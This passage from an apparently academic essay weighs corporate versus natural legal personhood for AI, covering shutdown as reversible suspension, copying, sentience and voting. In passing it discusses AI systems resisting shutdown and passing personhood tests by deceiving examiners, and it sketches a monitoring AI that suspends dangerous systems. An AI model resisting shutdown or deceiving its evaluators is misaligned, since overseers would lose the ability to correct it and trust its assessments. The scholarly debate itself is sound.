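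Alexander and colleagues also raise what they call the non-identity problem. A man who incorporates his art supply shop does not become the company, but he can control it because he is already a person. If a legislature created a corporation for a robot, the robot would still be an object with no right to control anything. The law could require the company's officers to follow the robot's requests, but this seems incoherent to Alexander and colleagues, since in law an object cannot speak or request anything.

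Putting a program in control of a company is easier than some accounts suggest. Contracts often tie obligations to things that cannot speak, such as a share index or a thermometer. A company could bind itself to follow a program's output in the same way, as in Shawn Bayern's scheme for an LLC run by software. But the program would have control only in practice, because it could not bring a claim in its own name if the officers broke the agreement.

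### Dissolving a company and switching off an AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, among others, fear that rights for AI would prevent humans from shutting down a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that this problem does not arise for corporate persons, because a state's power to dissolve any corporation it has created is already an off-switch.

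This overstates what states can do. They have reserved powers over charters since *Dartmouth College*, but they still need legal grounds and a fair procedure to dissolve a company. More importantly, if a court dissolved an AI's company, the company would lose its legal status and its bank account, but the model would keep running on somebody's servers. Alexander and Simon are right on the narrower point that corporate status would not give the model itself a right to keep running.

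Most of their paper concerns AI systems that the law might one day recognise as natural persons. They do not think current language models qualify, and they do not recommend building systems that would. The criteria they suggest are reasoning, autonomy, an identity that persists over time, sentience or consciousness, a strong inclination to act morally, and the ability to keep promises. They leave open whether each criterion is necessary. They assume that a system that met the criteria would have a right to go on existing.

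Even so, they argue, the government could switch the system off. If its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and current state are saved, the shutdown is reversible, unlike death. The system would experience nothing while off and could later resume where it stopped. They see such a pause as restricting the system's liberty without ending its existence, and the law already restricts human liberty for public safety, for example by quarantining people with infectious diseases.

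Alexander and Simon sketch a procedure modelled on quarantine. A trusted monitoring AI, not itself a person, could suspend a system that showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart it, and a representative the system had chosen in advance would argue its case. The board would review longer suspensions at intervals, and the government would have to justify each extension. They accept that a permanent suspension amounts to deletion, so the government might have to keep looking for ways to make the system safe.

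They also expect the guarantee to make shutdown easier, because a system that believes it will be restarted has less reason to resist. This works only if the system believes the promise and the government can find every running copy. Their criteria may also understate the problem, since a system that was never inclined to act morally probably would not qualify as a person. The difficult case is a system that passes the tests and then changes, or that passes by deceiving its examiners.

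The state can revoke corporate personhood, which is an advantage if an AI has no interests of its own, because legislators can correct a mistake. But corporate status is inadequate for an AI with interests, because a right that the state can withdraw whenever policy changes is poor protection against slavery or destruction. Alexander and colleagues call this the derogability problem.

### Copying

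Brakel's objection that developers could mass-produce AI persons is strongest against rights that the law gives to each person, such as the vote. If each copy of a model could vote, a developer could win a mayoral election by buying servers to run more copies. People can also multiply companies, but at much greater cost.

One reason to favour the corporate model for lawsuits is that AI systems can be copied. Alexander and Simon describe a single language model as running in billions of brief, overlapping instances, none of which has the lasting identity needed to hold it to a promise. An instance that defrauds someone on Tuesday may no longer exist on Wednesday. If the law treated all of a business's instances as one registered entity with one bank account, the victim could sue that entity without proving which copy was at fault.

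A robot that keeps all its memories in its own hardware, and that nobody can back up, would be easier to count. Alexander and Simon think such robots might establish a persistent identity sooner than chatbots could. The robots would also be harder to suspend and restore safely, since no spare copy would exist if the hardware failed.

### Sentience

Almost nobody thinks a corporation can feel anything, but researchers disagree about whether AI could. Some believe the right kind of computation would be enough for consciousness, while others think it requires a living brain. A group that included Simon found no obvious technical barrier to building systems with the features that leading theories associate with consciousness. Chesterman sees no evidence of consciousness in any existing system, and warns that granting rights too early would "mistake eloquence for experience".

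If AI systems feel nothing, they resemble corporations in the way that matters most to normative individualists, and a legislature could refuse them rights without wronging them. The corporate model would then be the right kind, though Chesterman's alternatives might still work better.

A sentient AI would have a stronger claim to rights than any corporation. Its pain would matter for its own sake, so its rights could not depend only on whether they were useful to humans. Corporate personhood would protect its money but would not restrict how its owner treated it. Alexander and colleagues compare this to responding to slavery by setting up companies with controlling interests in slaves instead of freeing them.

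Alexander and colleagues try not to assume that AI will be sentient. They ask which legal status would best keep the law coherent, meaning free of contradictions and arbitrary exceptions. They think today's systems should remain objects, because treating them as persons would cause more confusion than it removed. But people may come to treat humanlike robots as companions, and want to marry them, leave them money or free them from their owners. The robots may ask for the same things. Corporate status would not satisfy all these demands, because companies cannot marry. The researchers tentatively conclude that some future systems should have the same kind of personhood as humans, with official identity documents and rights that the state cannot normally withdraw.

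The argument from coherence also needs a view about sentience or moral status. A legislature could keep family law consistent by refusing to let anyone marry a robot, just as it already refuses to let people marry their dogs. Ohio's House Bill 469 would prohibit marriage to robots. If the robots felt nothing, the law might make their human companions unhappy, but it would not be contradictory. The refusal would look like slavery only if somebody might be wronged.

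Alexander and colleagues argue persuasively against using corporate status as an interim step for AI while the science is unsettled. A company has rights because the state grants them, whereas humans have rights because of what they are, so a corporate person cannot gradually become a natural one. Giving an AI the right to own property would not help anyone find out whether it can suffer.

Ehrett worries that personhood for AI would tie status to intelligence and so lower the standing of people with intellectual disabilities. This is a good reason not to use test scores to decide which AI systems deserve human rights. But it is a weak argument against giving AI the legal status of a corporation, because the personhood of a company such as Hobby Lobby does not depend on intelligence.

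### Conditions for joining the demos

In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue that an AI could be entitled to vote only if it were affected by a government's decisions or subject to its laws. It must also be a moral patient, meaning something that others can wrong for its own sake, or a moral agent, or perhaps both. They do not claim that existing systems meet these conditions.

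The table applies the conditions to corporations and AI systems, using the all-subjected principle.

| Condition | Corporation | AI system now | AI system with corporate-style personhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to the law in its own name | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moral patient | No, on almost every view | Disputed | Disputed |
| Moral agent | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

Corporations might qualify as agents on List and Pettit's account, but they are not moral patients unless Kenneth Silver is right about their experiences. If members of the demos must be moral patients, corporations cannot join. An AI system could in principle meet all three conditions, which would give it a better claim to membership than Hobby Lobby has.

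Corporate-style personhood would change only whether an AI meets the condition of being subject to the law. At present, legal duties concerning an AI fall on its developer or user, and the AI is only the object of those duties. If a legislature required an AI to pay its own damages and taxes, the AI itself would be subject to the law. Hasnas's argument for corporate voting starts from that kind of subjection, and an AI's advocates could argue the same way. They would still have to show that the AI was an agent or a patient, and answer the objection that its developer could make a million more like it.
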